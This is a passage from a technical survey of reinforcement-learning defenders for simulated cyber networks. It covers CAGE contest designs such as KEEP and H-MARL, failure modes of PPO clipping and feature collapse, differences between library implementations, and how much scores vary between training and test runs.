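In CAGE 4, the mask prevents a hidden penalty. While an agent is carrying out a long action, the simulator silently discards any new one but still deducts a point if the discarded action was Restore. The documented observation doesn't show whether an agent is busy. KEEP and H-MARL, the contest's two defenders with public code and trained policies, each have their own check for this. Rice and colleagues switched the check off in the trained defenders, which lowered KEEP's score by 99.58 points per episode and H-MARL's by 145.98. H-MARL executed the same actions at every step with or without the check, so its whole loss came from penalties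 for discarded Restores. The check also affects learning. In all four pairs of runs, KEEP trained without it was ahead after 100 updates but behind from 200 onwards.

### Remembering earlier alerts

CAGE 4 reports each alert only once, so a defender that is busy elsewhere at that moment gets no later sign of it. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) added a simple memory that keeps every alert in the observation until the defender has taken a recovery action on the host. This improved a PPO team's reward by 12%. Adding evidence of malicious files, which Analyse uncovers, improved it by a further 42%, and adding records of intruders touching decoys improved it by another 11%.

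The drawback of this memory is that a false alarm stays in the observation until the defender uses a recovery on a clean machine. This may be one reason the PPO team without a hierarchy wasted about 28 of its 38 recoveries per episode, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

A single bit of memory can also help. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave a CAGE 2 defender one bit recording whether its last action had worked. It averaged −14.43 against B-line, compared with −16.80 for an earlier design without the bit. Hiding the bit from the trained defender lowered its score to −30.42. This larger drop reflects how much the trained policy relied on the bit, so it overstates what a defender would lose by training without it.

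### Specialists and a controller

Defending against the B-line and Meander attackers requires different strategies, and a single policy has to compromise between them. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Highnam and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning entry in the first CAGE contest, which used one PPO policy trained against each attacker. A third policy, the controller, uses the observation at every step to choose which specialist acts. The specialists also received a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for actions with uncertain outcomes, which nearly doubled performance against B-line.

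Each specialist did much worse against the other attacker. The B-line specialist averaged −10.80 against B-line and −61.05 against Meander, while the Meander specialist averaged −7.06 against Meander and −38.52 against B-line. The controller scored −11.01 against B-line and −5.84 against Meander. A controller always given the attacker's identity did about the same overall, with −10.70 and −6.12, while one that chose at random scored −41.68 and −33.52.

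The same design was less reliable in CAGE 2. Over 100 steps, the learned controller picked the right specialist only 30.3% of the time against B-line and 42.9% against Meander. When it had to decide within four steps, it never identified Meander. Foley and colleagues therefore replaced it with two simpler controllers that decide once, at the fourth step. One is a rule that diagnoses Meander if the attacker has scanned two different hosts by then. The other is a bandit, a simple learner that keeps a table of guesses for each sequence of four observations, gaining a point when a guess is right and losing one when it is wrong. Both identified the attacker every time in 1,000 episodes.

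| Controller | Attacker | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, learned | B-line | −2.83 | −3.56 | −8.09 |
| CAGE 1, learned | Meander | −2.66 | −3.22 | −4.58 |
| CAGE 2, learned | B-line | −3.95 | −6.38 | −13.14 |
| CAGE 2, learned | Meander | −7.36 | −11.33 | −21.21 |
| CAGE 2, bandit | B-line | −3.62 | −6.26 | −13.00 |
| CAGE 2, bandit | Meander | −6.88 | −10.06 | −17.56 |

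The CAGE 2 rows use the same pair of specialists, so they differ only in the controller. Perfect identification of the attacker improved the score by less than four points against Meander and by almost nothing against B-line. These gains are surprisingly small, given that the B-line specialist alone averaged −269.64 against Meander. The learned controller chooses again at every step, so it can probably recover from a wrong choice before the damage builds up.

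A controller that decides only once can't recover in this way. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, slowed Meander by making it idle about half the time. The CAGE 2 winner, a Cardiff University defender with handwritten rules for choosing between specialists, then picked the B-line specialist and did far worse than against the faster original. Foley and colleagues' scanning rule probably has the same weakness, since a slow Meander may have scanned only one host by step four. Nyberg and Johnson (2024), in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, add that Cardiff's rules would need rewriting for each new network.

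### Voting among policies

With an ensemble of policies, the defender doesn't need to identify the attacker. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) trained seven PPO policies with different settings and different mixtures of attackers. Each policy receives the same observation and votes for an action, and the policies' earlier test scores break ties. A larger version takes a vote among five ensembles, with 37 policies in all.

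CAGE 2 ranks defenders by the sum of their average scores across the attackers and episode lengths. The larger ensemble scored −57.14, second to Cardiff's −54.57, and the smaller one scored −58.62. The same team's best single policy scored −69.91, and one tuned with an automatic search scored −73.44. The larger ensemble needs about 28 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for the task but roughly a hundred times as long as the tuned policy needs.

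Voting made the defence more fragile to changes in host identity. Wolk and colleagues swapped the identities of a few hosts, which left the network's structure equivalent. The larger ensemble's score fell to −166.2 when they swapped user machines and −172.3 when they swapped two servers, while the tuned policy's score fell to −95.2 and −165.6. The ensemble's members may differ in their training, but they all process the observation in the same way, so voting can't correct an error they share.

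### Why a fixed observation ties a policy to one network

In CAGE 2, each group of four bits in the observation always describes the same host, and each output always refers to the same action on the same host. The policy's weights are tied to these positions. If the policy learns to respond to an alert in positions 21 to 24 with a certain decoy, it cannot apply that response to a similar host elsewhere in the list. If two hosts swap positions, the policy treats each as if it were the other.

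Adding a host causes a more basic problem, because the observation grows from 52 bits to 56 and the action list from 145 to 156, and the trained neural network no longer fits them. Designers can reserve empty positions in advance, but the policy would not have learned how to use them. According to *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025), most learned defenders use this kind of fixed-input network.

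An entity-based policy instead receives a list of objects, each with its own features. Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, built one for Yawning Titan. Each node's features are its vulnerability and compromise status. The same small neural network encodes every node, and a Transformer then updates each node's encoding with information from the others. One output chooses between restoring a node and making it less vulnerable, and another scores every node to choose the target. Because all nodes share the same weights, the list can have any length and any order.

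They trained this policy and an ordinary PPO policy for 10 million steps. When the network's layout stayed fixed, both learned well. When the layout changed every episode, the ordinary policy struggled and the entity-based one still came close to the maximum of 100 points, which means no compromised nodes at any step. They then tested one entity-based policy from each training size on 1,000 random networks of each size, without further training:

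| Trained on | Tested on 10 nodes | Tested on 20 nodes | Tested on 40 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nodes | 93.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
| 20 nodes | 93.8 | 96.2 | 95.5 |
| 40 nodes | 92.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |

Scores rise with network size partly because the same attacker compromises a smaller share of a larger network, so the fair comparison is within a column. Most differences are small, but the policy trained on 20 nodes lost 4.5% of a 40-node network on average, nearly twice as much as the other two policies did. The policy trained on 40 nodes scored as low as 16.1 in at least one 10-node episode. The standard deviation for this combination is 7.65 in the results table but 0.87 in the paper's text. The attacker was the same throughout and the task had only one type of node, so the results are evidence only about changes in network size and layout.

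The design can also cause errors because the policy chooses the action and the target independently. Suppose the best options are to restore node A or protect node B. If the policy gives each action and each node a probability of 50%, it will restore B or protect A half the time. Wolk and colleagues used a similar split in CAGE 2 and scored −120.15, worse than the organisers' basic PPO defender at −95.47. They suspected more tuning would have helped.

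### Graph policies and KEEP

A graph policy also uses the connections between machines. In the design by King and colleagues, each host is a node with its own features. A graph neural network averages each host's description with those of its neighbours, so after two layers each description includes information from hosts up to two connections away. The same weights then turn each description into scores for the actions on that host, and a softmax across all hosts and actions converts the scores into probabilities. A new host adds another row of scores. For actions on a connection, such as blocking traffic between two subnets, the policy combines the descriptions of the two ends.

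This gives the policy only a local view. When King and colleagues removed a server from CAGE 2, the simplest version rarely defended the user machines, apparently because it couldn't compare their condition with that of distant hosts. Removing the server had very little effect on a second version, which adds a summary of the whole network to every host's description.

On the standard CAGE 2 network, the version with the summary scored −60.14, slightly worse than the −57.30 of a graph policy that still read the hosts in a fixed order. When King and colleagues shuffled all the hosts, the summary version's score changed by less than 2%, while the fixed-order policy's score fell to −1,951, about as bad as choosing actions at random. Both flexible versions still struggled when eight extra user machines nearly doubled the attack surface.

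For CAGE 4, King and colleagues trained five copies of the version with the summary, one for each defending agent. Rice and colleagues call the resulting system KEEP. It came fifth overall and was the best entry with a learned policy. It scored −193.68, a result that Rice and colleagues reproduced closely. The agent with the largest subnet analysed hosts more often, while the other four mainly used firewall rules.

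Adaptations can also do harm when a designer uses only some of them. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes agents called TERLA, which wait for actions to finish, receive extra rewards for useful behaviour and choose targets by a separate method. They matched plain PPO's defence while taking fewer disruptive actions. With only the first two of these changes, PPO scored −6,300, compared with −2,825 for plain PPO. The partly adapted agent restored and blocked more often but couldn't direct these actions at the right machines.

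### Separate and shared critics

The five CAGE 4 defenders share one reward, which makes it hard to tell whose actions earned it. If an intruder disrupts a server in one zone, the defenders in the other zones lose points too, whatever they did.

Independent PPO (IPPO) gives each agent its own policy and critic, which both observe only that agent's part of the network. The critic can't predict losses elsewhere, so these add noise to the agent's advantage estimates. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) gives the critic information about the whole network during training, while each policy still observes only its own part. This should reduce the noise, because the critic can account for events elsewhere in the network. After training, the agents don't need the critic and can act without sharing observations.

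In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the shared critic did better during training but worse in testing. Over 100 test episodes, the team with separate critics averaged −179.8 and the team with the shared critic −245.7, with standard deviations of 93 and 133. Singh and colleagues suggest that the individual policies couldn't use information available only to the critic. By contrast, *Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) reports that actor-critic defenders did better under centralised training than when learning independently. The better choice seems to depend on the algorithm and the task.

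### H-MARL

A CAGE 4 agent can have up to 242 actions. H-MARL, the hierarchical design by Singh and colleagues, divides them by purpose. A master policy decides whether to investigate or recover, and a sub-policy for that task then picks the action and the host. Each sub-policy receives only the part of the observation relevant to its task, so the recovery sub-policy receives the hosts with signs of compromise and not every alert. All the policies learn through independent PPO.

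In the Expert version, the master is a handwritten rule that chooses recovery if there is evidence of compromise on a host and investigation otherwise. The Meta version trains a master with PPO while keeping the already trained sub-policies fixed. The Collective version trains the master and sub-policies together.

| Defender | Average score | Useful recoveries | Wasted recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
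| PPO team without a hierarchy | −179.8 | 10.45 | 27.99 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.5 | 6.07 | 2.20 |
| H-MARL Meta | −181.6 | 5.79 | 3.74 |
| H-MARL Collective | −237.6 | 3.41 | 5.79 |

Expert clearly scored best, and Rice and colleagues also reproduced its score closely, but much of its advantage comes from the rule. With a learned master, the hierarchy scored about the same as the team without one but wasted far fewer recoveries. Its master trained three to five times faster than the ordinary team, not counting the time spent training the sub-policies first. The Collective result shows why the master and sub-policies were trained separately. While the sub-policies are still poor, a good choice by the master can lead to a bad outcome, so the master learns from misleading rewards.

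The handwritten rule works well only when the right choice is clear. Singh and colleagues added a third sub-policy that blocks traffic between zones, which can stop an intruder but also interrupts people's work. No simple rule covered when to use it, so when there was no evidence of compromise, they had the Expert master choose it at random a quarter of the time. Expert's training then became unstable, while the learned master converged quickly to a better defence.

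## Where the clipped update breaks down

A clipped step contributes no gradient, so it cannot correct its own probability ratio when updates for other steps push that ratio further past the limit.

### A two-sample example

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, isolate this effect in a policy network with a single working feature. In a version for network defence, the defender has two actions, Restore and Monitor, and the feature x measures the strength of an alert. It is 1 for an alert on an office computer and 3 for an alert on a server. The policy has one adjustable weight w:

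$$P(\text{Restore}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-wx}}$$

At the start w is 0, so the policy chooses Restore half the time in both situations. The recording contains one Restore step in each situation, with equal positive advantages. With ε at 0.2, each step stops contributing to the gradient once the probability of Restore in its situation reaches 60%.

| Point in the round | Restore on the office computer | Ratio | Restore on the server | Ratio |
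|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Server step reaches its limit | 53% | 1.07 | 60% | 1.20 |
| Office step reaches its limit | 60% | 1.20 | 77% | 1.54 |

The server step reaches its limit first, and its gradient becomes zero. The office step is still below its limit, so it keeps raising w, which also makes Restore more likely on the server. When the office step stops, the server's ratio is 1.54. If the feature had opposite signs in the two situations, each step would lower the other's probability, and a good action could be less likely after the round than before it.

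### How far the ratios escape

The general condition comes from Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*. Suppose that step t has already passed its limit. A small enough adjustment will move its ratio even further out if

$$\left\langle \nabla L^{\text{CLIP}},\, \nabla \rho_t \right\rangle \hat{A}_t > 0$$

The angle brackets compare the direction in which all the steps together move the network with the direction that would raise this step's ratio. For a good action, the condition holds when the two directions broadly agree. Wang and colleagues checked a million samples from standard benchmark tasks and found that it held for 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task. On almost all the tasks, ratios rose above 4, far beyond the upper limit of 1.2. Optimisers with momentum can make this worse because they carry over part of the earlier adjustments, so a ratio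 can keep moving after its own gradient has fallen to zero.

When a defender picks from a list of actions, an action's probability ratio can't exceed one divided by its old probability. An action that had a probability of 25% can't go above a ratio of 4. But an untrained CAGE 2 policy gives each of its 145 actions a probability of about 0.7%, so the ratio can reach about 145.

A ratio within the clipping limits doesn't guarantee a small policy change, because it measures only the change in the recorded action's probability. Suppose the old policy chose Monitor 50% of the time and Restore and Analyse 25% each, and the recorded action was Restore. If the new policy keeps Restore at 25% but cuts Analyse to 0.1%, the ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence is about 1.18, more than 100 times the limit TRPO used. Wang and colleagues proved that with three or more actions, the divergence can grow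 without bound while the ratio stays within its limits.

In *Simple Policy Optimization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) regard this as an extreme case because it involves only one recorded step. A large recording would also include steps where the old policy chose Analyse, and the change would show in their ratios. Over enough data, the average distance of the ratios from 1 is twice the total variation distance, another measure of how much two policies differ. Clipping would therefore enforce a trust region on average if it kept all the ratios within their limits, but it doesn't, and this is the more serious problem.

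### Proposed remedies

Wang and colleagues made two changes to the objective. First, they added a rollback, which reverses the objective's slope once a ratio has passed its limit, so that step's gradient pulls the ratio back. Second, they used the KL divergence instead of the ratio to determine when the rollback applies. They proved that optimising the resulting objective never makes the policy worse, and their version learned faster and scored higher than PPO on several benchmarks.

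Xie and colleagues replaced clipping with a penalty that grows with the square of the ratio's distance from 1:

$$L^{\text{SPO}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\rho_t \hat{A}_t - \frac{|\hat{A}_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2\right]$$

For a good action, this is highest when the ratio is 1 + ε, and for a bad one when it is 1 − ε. A step that has gone too far still has a gradient, which points back towards the limit. In the two-sample example, the office and server ratios would settle at about 1.08 and 1.24, instead of 1.20 and 1.54. The server's ratio still slightly exceeds its limit because the two steps push the same weight in opposite directions.

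Xie and colleagues compared this method, called SPO, with PPO on six simulated robot tasks, with five seeds each. They recorded the largest average distance of the ratios from 1 in any batch during training:

| Policy network | PPO's largest average distance | SPO's largest average distance | Tasks where PPO scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 0.16 to 0.23 on four tasks, over 2,500 on two | 0.07 to 0.18 | 3 of 6 |
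| 7 layers | 113 to 4,019 | 0.16 to 0.19 | 0 of 6 |

With a deeper neural network, PPO's score fell on all six tasks, while SPO's rose on five. But with the smaller network, PPO kept its ratios under control on four tasks and scored higher than SPO on three of those. Many network defenders also use small neural networks, so the robot results are not a strong reason to expect a large gain from switching to SPO. The robots also choose from a continuous range of movements, where ratios have no natural ceiling.

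Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, instead keep the clipped objective and multiply each round's total change in θ by a fixed factor, which is 1 in ordinary PPO. Choosing another factor improved scores by 5–10% on two of three groups of tasks, but not on the third. They also note that clipping defines no formal trust region, but that a framework called mirror learning gives it theoretical guarantees of improvement and convergence.

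### From shrinking features to collapse

Ratios that escape the clipping range can also be part of a larger failure that develops over a long training run. Moalla and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games for 100 million frames and on four simulated robots for 5 million steps, with five seeds per setting. They kept the learning rate constant, whereas the 2017 Atari tests reduced it to zero. They tested 4, 6 and 8 epochs on Atari and 10, 15 and 20 on the robots.

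The failure begins because the training data changes. As a policy improves, it reaches new situations and stops reaching old ones, and the critic's targets change too. For example, a defender that learns to stop intruders early will gradually see fewer compromised servers. The network has to keep fitting new data with weights shaped by old data, and more epochs fit it more closely to each batch of recorded data.

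The policy's internal description of each situation then deteriorates. The outputs of the last hidden layer are called features, and the final layer turns them into action probabilities. Moalla and colleagues collected the features for many situations in a matrix and measured its approximate rank, the smallest number of independent directions that accounts for 99% of the variation:

$$\text{rank} = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_j^2} > 0.99\right\}$$

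Here D is the number of neurons in the layer, and the singular values σ_j, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how much the features vary in each direction. A rank of 50 means the policy can distinguish situations in about 50 independent ways. The rank eventually fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot set-ups (four robots, each with two types of neuron). The inputs to the feature neurons grew steadily larger in every game and robot task, and did so before any fall in rank.

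As the rank falls, the features of different situations line up, as in the two-sample example. Adjustments for one situation then carry over to all the others, and the ratio limits stop working. In games that collapsed, the ratios below the lower limit were furthest below it when the rank was very low or most neurons were dead (output zero in every situation). Moalla and colleagues found no significant link between feature quality and the size of the ratio violations while the features were still rich.

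The network also loses plasticity, the ability to learn something new. To measure this, the experimenters trained saved copies of the policy, each for a fixed number of updates, to imitate a randomly initialised network. Later copies had higher error, which rose sharply around the time the rank collapsed.

Eventually, nearly all the feature neurons are dead and only the final layer's constant terms affect the output. The policy then gives almost the same probability to every action in every situation. Scores collapsed in three of the six games and for three of the four robots, and the policies did not recover. Extra epochs brought the collapse forward, but the score in the game Phoenix also collapsed with the standard four epochs, during a run of 200 million steps.

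In Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the policy collapsed, so the critic did not cause the failure. Moalla and colleagues restrict their causal claim to the period around the collapse, when poor features and failing ratio limits make each other worse. None of their tasks was a cyber gym. Stable-Baselines3's default network for a CAGE 2 defender has the same two layers of 64 neurons as their robot policies, but a typical defender trains on a different kind of input and often for less time.

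To test whether the features were responsible, they added a penalty called Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO):

$$L^{\text{PFO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left\lVert \phi_\theta(s_t) - \phi_{\text{old}}(s_t) \right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here φ is the input to the feature neurons. The penalty discourages large changes in φ within a round, much as clipping does for action probabilities. In the games Phoenix and NameThisGame, it kept more neurons alive, raised the rank and brought the ratios closer to their limits. None of the 15 runs per game collapsed. This is good evidence that the features contribute to the collapse, because the penalty acts on them directly and the clipping rule stayed the same.

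Other changes had mixed results. Resetting the optimiser's momentum after each recording improved the features but did not reliably prevent collapse. Sharing layers between the policy and critic helped in games with frequent rewards but did harm in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. Sharing also helped in Phoenix, but hiding 90% of the game's rewards made it harmful. A defender with sparse rewards may therefore be safer with separate networks.

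### Supposedly identical implementations

A training failure may also come from the code. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues traced most of PPO's gain over TRPO to implementation details. According to Xie and colleagues, a large 2021 comparison by Andrychowicz and colleagues and the 2022 post on PPO's 37 implementation details also found that performance depends heavily on these details.

Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, tested whether popular libraries still differ. Using matching settings, they trained five agents on each of 56 Atari games with each of five versions of PPO. Half of the agents trained with Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's Baselines beat a professional human tester's score, compared with fewer than 15% of those trained with RLlib and Tianshou. Hundal and colleagues suspect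 serious bugs in these two libraries, but they looked for causes only among the three better ones.

The PPO implementations in Baselines, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL did about equally well overall but differed significantly in nine games. In Atlantis, Baselines averaged 2,088,141 points, while the other two scored under a million. The cause was the maximum episode length, which is a setting in the Atari software rather than part of PPO. When Hundal and colleagues gave Baselines the same limit as the others, its Atlantis score fell to 848,218, and three of the nine differences disappeared. Differences in gradient clipping and in averaging gradients across processes did not explain any of the nine, and six remain unexplained.

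Hundal and colleagues also repeated an earlier study of a different algorithm using another library's code, and two of its three conclusions changed. They list 23 papers that treat different implementations as equivalent, including the CAGE 2 network defence experiments by Wolk and colleagues, and warn that this could invalidate comparisons between close scores. The much larger gap between Wolk's ensembles and the basic PPO defender is less likely to come from the library alone.

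### The October 2026 convergence analysis

Theory can help to explain which settings interact. The February 2026 analysis by Döring and colleagues treated errors in the advantages as given. In October, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, modelled how these errors arise. The critic's mistakes distort the policy's updates, each policy update changes what the critic should predict, and both learn from the same reused recording. Their theorem bounds the policy's average squared gradient over training:

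$$\text{average of } \lVert\nabla J\rVert^2 \le \frac{A_0 + 4F + C}{1 - c}$$

A₀ covers the remaining improvement and the noise in the updates, C covers the critic's errors, and F covers the effects of reused data and clipping. c measures how strongly errors in the policy and the critic feed into each other, and the theorem requires it to be below 1. The feedback doubles the bound when c is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when c is 0.9. A second bound covers the critic's own error.

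The feedback c grows with the square of the policy's learning rate divided by the critic's, so halving the policy's rate cuts c to a quarter. Setting λ to 1 makes c zero but makes the advantage estimates noisier.

The part of F that comes from policy change within a round is

$$8G^2A_{\max}^2\,\kappa\left[(1+\sqrt{H})^2 + (1+1/\epsilon)^2\right]$$

where κ is the most KL divergence allowed during the round, H is the number of steps in an episode, and G limits how sharply the network's output can respond to its parameters. With 100-step episodes and ε at 0.2, the first term in the square brackets is 121 and the second, which comes from clipping, is 36. Reducing κ shrinks both. Reducing ε to 0.1 without changing κ raises the clipping term to 121, so a tighter clip limit is not automatically safer. These are upper limits on the error, though, and the actual error may behave differently.

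Under suitable schedules, the average squared gradient falls in proportion to T^(−2/5), where T is the number of updates. Halving it takes about 5.7 times as many updates and roughly 11 times as many episodes, because each update also needs more recorded episodes.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The policy must observe the full state, every relevant action must keep some minimum probability, the critic must be able to represent the true values exactly, and the KL limit must hold at every adjustment. Su and colleagues also use unnormalised advantages, recompute them before each update, and train the critic on complete observed returns. Standard code does none of these. Su and colleagues state that the result does not cover unrestricted neural-network PPO and that breaking its conditions doesn't mean training will diverge.

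Their experiments use very small tasks. In one with eight steps, they measured how much the critic's errors distorted clipping after 64 updates on each recording. The distortion with a fast-learning critic was about a fifth as large as with a slow one. With 16 updates, no step reached its clip limit, so there was no distortion.

### Tuning in two security projects

Project Odin, part of the UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, trained a PPO attacker to reach a target machine as quickly as possible. When the researchers switched from a fixed target to a randomly chosen one, the attacker got stuck repeating one action. They fixed this by steadily reducing the learning rate during training. This suggests that the later updates had been too large, although a lower fixed rate or an entropy bonus might also have worked. The failure differed from that of the collapsed policies in Atari,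 which spread their choices almost evenly.

The other project trained two defenders for a simulated ship's control system. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security*, Wilson, Menzies and colleagues (2024) searched over eleven settings and found that the learning rate, the discount γ, the GAE factor λ and the clip limit had the most influence. The defence programme later listed batch size in place of γ.

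The paper gives two accounts of how the default settings performed. According to the abstract, they won only occasionally over a million steps and mostly drew, meaning time ran out before either side won. According to the section on tuning, they eventually reached an optimal policy, but more slowly. The tuned settings learned faster in both accounts. PPO kept improving with most combinations of settings, while two other multi-agent algorithms from the same library were unstable on this task.

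A thorough search can take a lot of compute. Tan and colleagues trained 2,400 agents per task to tune eleven settings for their PPO baseline. If a new method is tuned this heavily and the PPO defender it is compared with uses default settings, the difference in results may be due more to the tuning than to the method.

### What to log during training

The reward curve shows that training has gone wrong but not why. Four other measurements help to narrow down the cause:

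| Measurement | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between the old and new policies | Sudden jumps, or values far above the chosen target | A large change in a rare but important situation |
| Clip fraction, the share of ratios outside the limits | A steady rise | How far outside the limits the ratios are |
| Entropy | A fast drop towards zero, or a late return to its maximum | Whether the policy acts differently in different situations |
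| Critic error | Growing errors, or predictions no better than a constant | A collapse that affects only the policy |

Stable-Baselines3 estimates the KL divergence by averaging (ρ − 1) − ln ρ over the recorded steps. At the end of the two-sample example, the estimate is 0.063, about six times TRPO's limit. If the KL divergence and clip fraction both jump, lowering the learning rate or using fewer epochs is a sensible first response. The clip fraction counts a ratio of 1.21 the same as a ratio of 40, so it helps to log the largest ratio as well.

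Entropy needs to be compared with its maximum, which is 4.98 with all 145 CAGE 2 actions available but only about 3.0 if a mask leaves 20. Low entropy is normal late in training if the policy has learned a clear response to each situation, but it is a problem when the policy repeats one action in every situation, as Odin's attacker did.

The critic's raw squared error depends on the size of the rewards, and a few 10-point penalties can dominate it. Explained variance is easier to compare between runs:

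$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G_t - V(s_t))}{\text{Var}(G_t)}$$

The critic's explained variance is 1 when its predictions are perfect, 0 when they are no better than a constant, and negative when they are worse. In network defence it may never come close to 1, because the same alerts can precede very different losses.

All four measurements can look harmless after the kind of collapse that Moalla and colleagues found. The policy hardly changes, so the KL divergence is low and the ratios fall back within their limits. Entropy is high, which looks like healthy exploration, and the critic may predict the poor results accurately. Also measuring the rank of the policy's features and how much its action probabilities vary between situations would expose the problem.

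## How much trained defenders and their scores vary between runs

Even when PPO training goes well, two runs of the same code can produce defenders of very different quality, and two tests of the same defender can give different scores. Readers therefore can't tell from a single score whether an apparent improvement is real or comes from this variation. Of the 66 security papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, 38 did not discuss multiple training runs, and only 22 used several runs and analysed how much they varied.

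Rice and colleagues' November 2026 audit of CAGE 4 provides the most detailed measurements for network defence. They examined the graph-based PPO team KEEP and the Expert version of H-MARL, the hierarchical team with a handwritten master rule. Later papers use both teams as baselines because their code and trained policies are public.

### How the audit worked

Rice and colleagues ran each defender in its own container, a packaged copy of the software with every version fixed. Once they also fixed the random seeds, a short KEEP test gave exactly the same score on two machines with different processors. Any variation between later tests therefore came from random choices they could control.

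A standard test had 100 episodes of 500 steps, always with the same 100 seeds for the simulated network. They could then compare two versions of a defender episode by episode. They also saved the reward at every step, which the contest's own evaluation script does not do. Both published scores held up over four tests each:

| Defender | Published score | Audit's average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
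| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −202.61 to −180.07 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −140.61 to −122.08 |

Some tests used a more damaging attacker than the contest's standard one. It has the same actions, but it exploits and takes over hosts more readily and keeps returning to hosts it already controls. When it has full control of a host and could still explore further, it chooses to disrupt or degrade services 95% of the time, compared with 50% for the standard attacker. In single tests, KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65 against this attacker, and H-MARL's fell from −136.43 to −842.76.

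### One policy, many scores

KEEP picks each action at random according to its policy's probabilities. One different pick can change the rest of the episode, for example if it gives an intruder time to reach another server. The contest's script fixes the seed for the simulated network but not for these picks, so nobody can reproduce a leaderboard score exactly.

To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues tested KEEP four times on the same 100 episodes and changed only the seed for its actions. Scores for the same episode had a standard deviation of 59.39 points. The episodes also differed in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 21.03. Since variances add, the share that comes from the sampled actions and their consequences is

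$$\frac{59.39^2}{59.39^2 + 21.03^2} \approx 88.9\%$$

The 95% interval for this share is wide, from 71.6% to 99.8%, because a few episodes varied far more than the rest. Without the five most variable episodes, the share falls to 72.0%. The share was 83.1% for H-MARL over six tests and 98.4% for KEEP against the impact-focused attacker.

The two sources together give a single KEEP episode a standard deviation of about 63 points, so an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3. The top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard scored −113.81 and −118.46, a gap of 4.65 points. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, the difference between them has a standard error of about 8.9 points. Two equally good defenders would then score at least 4.65 points apart about 60% of the time, so the leaderboard scores aren't enough to tell which entry is better. By contrast, the 50.89-point gap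 between KEEP and H-MARL is more than five standard errors.

Always choosing the most probable action would remove this randomness, but it would also change how the defender behaves. KEEP scored −552.22 this way, almost three times its usual loss. A policy trained to mix its actions may depend on the mixing, for instance to avoid repeating an action that isn't working.

KEEP's copy of the evaluation script has another defect when it runs episodes in parallel. The script creates one simulated network per worker process and reuses it, so a 100-episode test with 12 workers contains at most 12 different episodes. Rice and colleagues knew of no published score produced with the parallel option.

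### One recipe, many policies

Measuring how well a training method works on average requires training again from new seeds, because repeated tests of one policy show only how well that policy performs. King and colleagues describe training "five independent instances" of their model for CAGE 4, but these are the five defenders on one team, not five repeats of the experiment.

KEEP's public training code also has defects that make repeats hard to interpret. It runs 25 copies of the simulator from the same seed and resets them to the same starting point before every update, so the team trains on a single network layout. It doesn't seed the processes that choose the actions, so two runs with identical settings diverge almost immediately. It generates 25 episodes per update but learns from only the first five.

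Rice and colleagues seeded the action choices and supplied a new layout for every episode. They kept the five-episode updates and stopped generating the 20 unused episodes. They then trained KEEP from scratch with three seeds for 2,000 updates, roughly the point at which a comment in the code places the end of improvement:

| Training seed | 800 updates | 1,200 updates | 1,600 updates | 2,000 updates (average of four tests) |
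|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4101 | −336.11 | −371.37 | −360.36 | −316.72 |
| 4102 | −341.08 | −286.33 | −223.98 | −218.71 |
| 4103 | −399.40 | −360.14 | −221.64 | −189.97 |

The final scores span 126.7 points, while the 95% interval for the released policy is 22.5 points wide. One run matched the released policy and two fell short. The run that was worst at 800 updates finished best, so a comparison at that point would have picked the wrong run. Two of the runs were still improving when training stopped, so part of the spread may reflect how fast each run learns.

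The top two teams on the leaderboard are 4.65 points apart, but the standard deviation of KEEP's three final scores is about 66.5 points. If the top two teams' methods vary as much as KEEP's, and each team trained once, two equally good methods would differ by at least 4.65 points about 96% of the time. The gap is therefore practically no evidence about which method is better.

Whether extra training helps can depend on the training seed. Rice and colleagues continued training the released KEEP policy against a milder version of the impact-focused attacker, using three seeds. Over three tests each, one run improved on the released policy by 69.8 points and the other two did worse by 52.1 and 124.2 points. The run that improved did better than the released policy in every test, and the other two did worse in every test. Against the full impact-focused attacker, all three runs improved on average.

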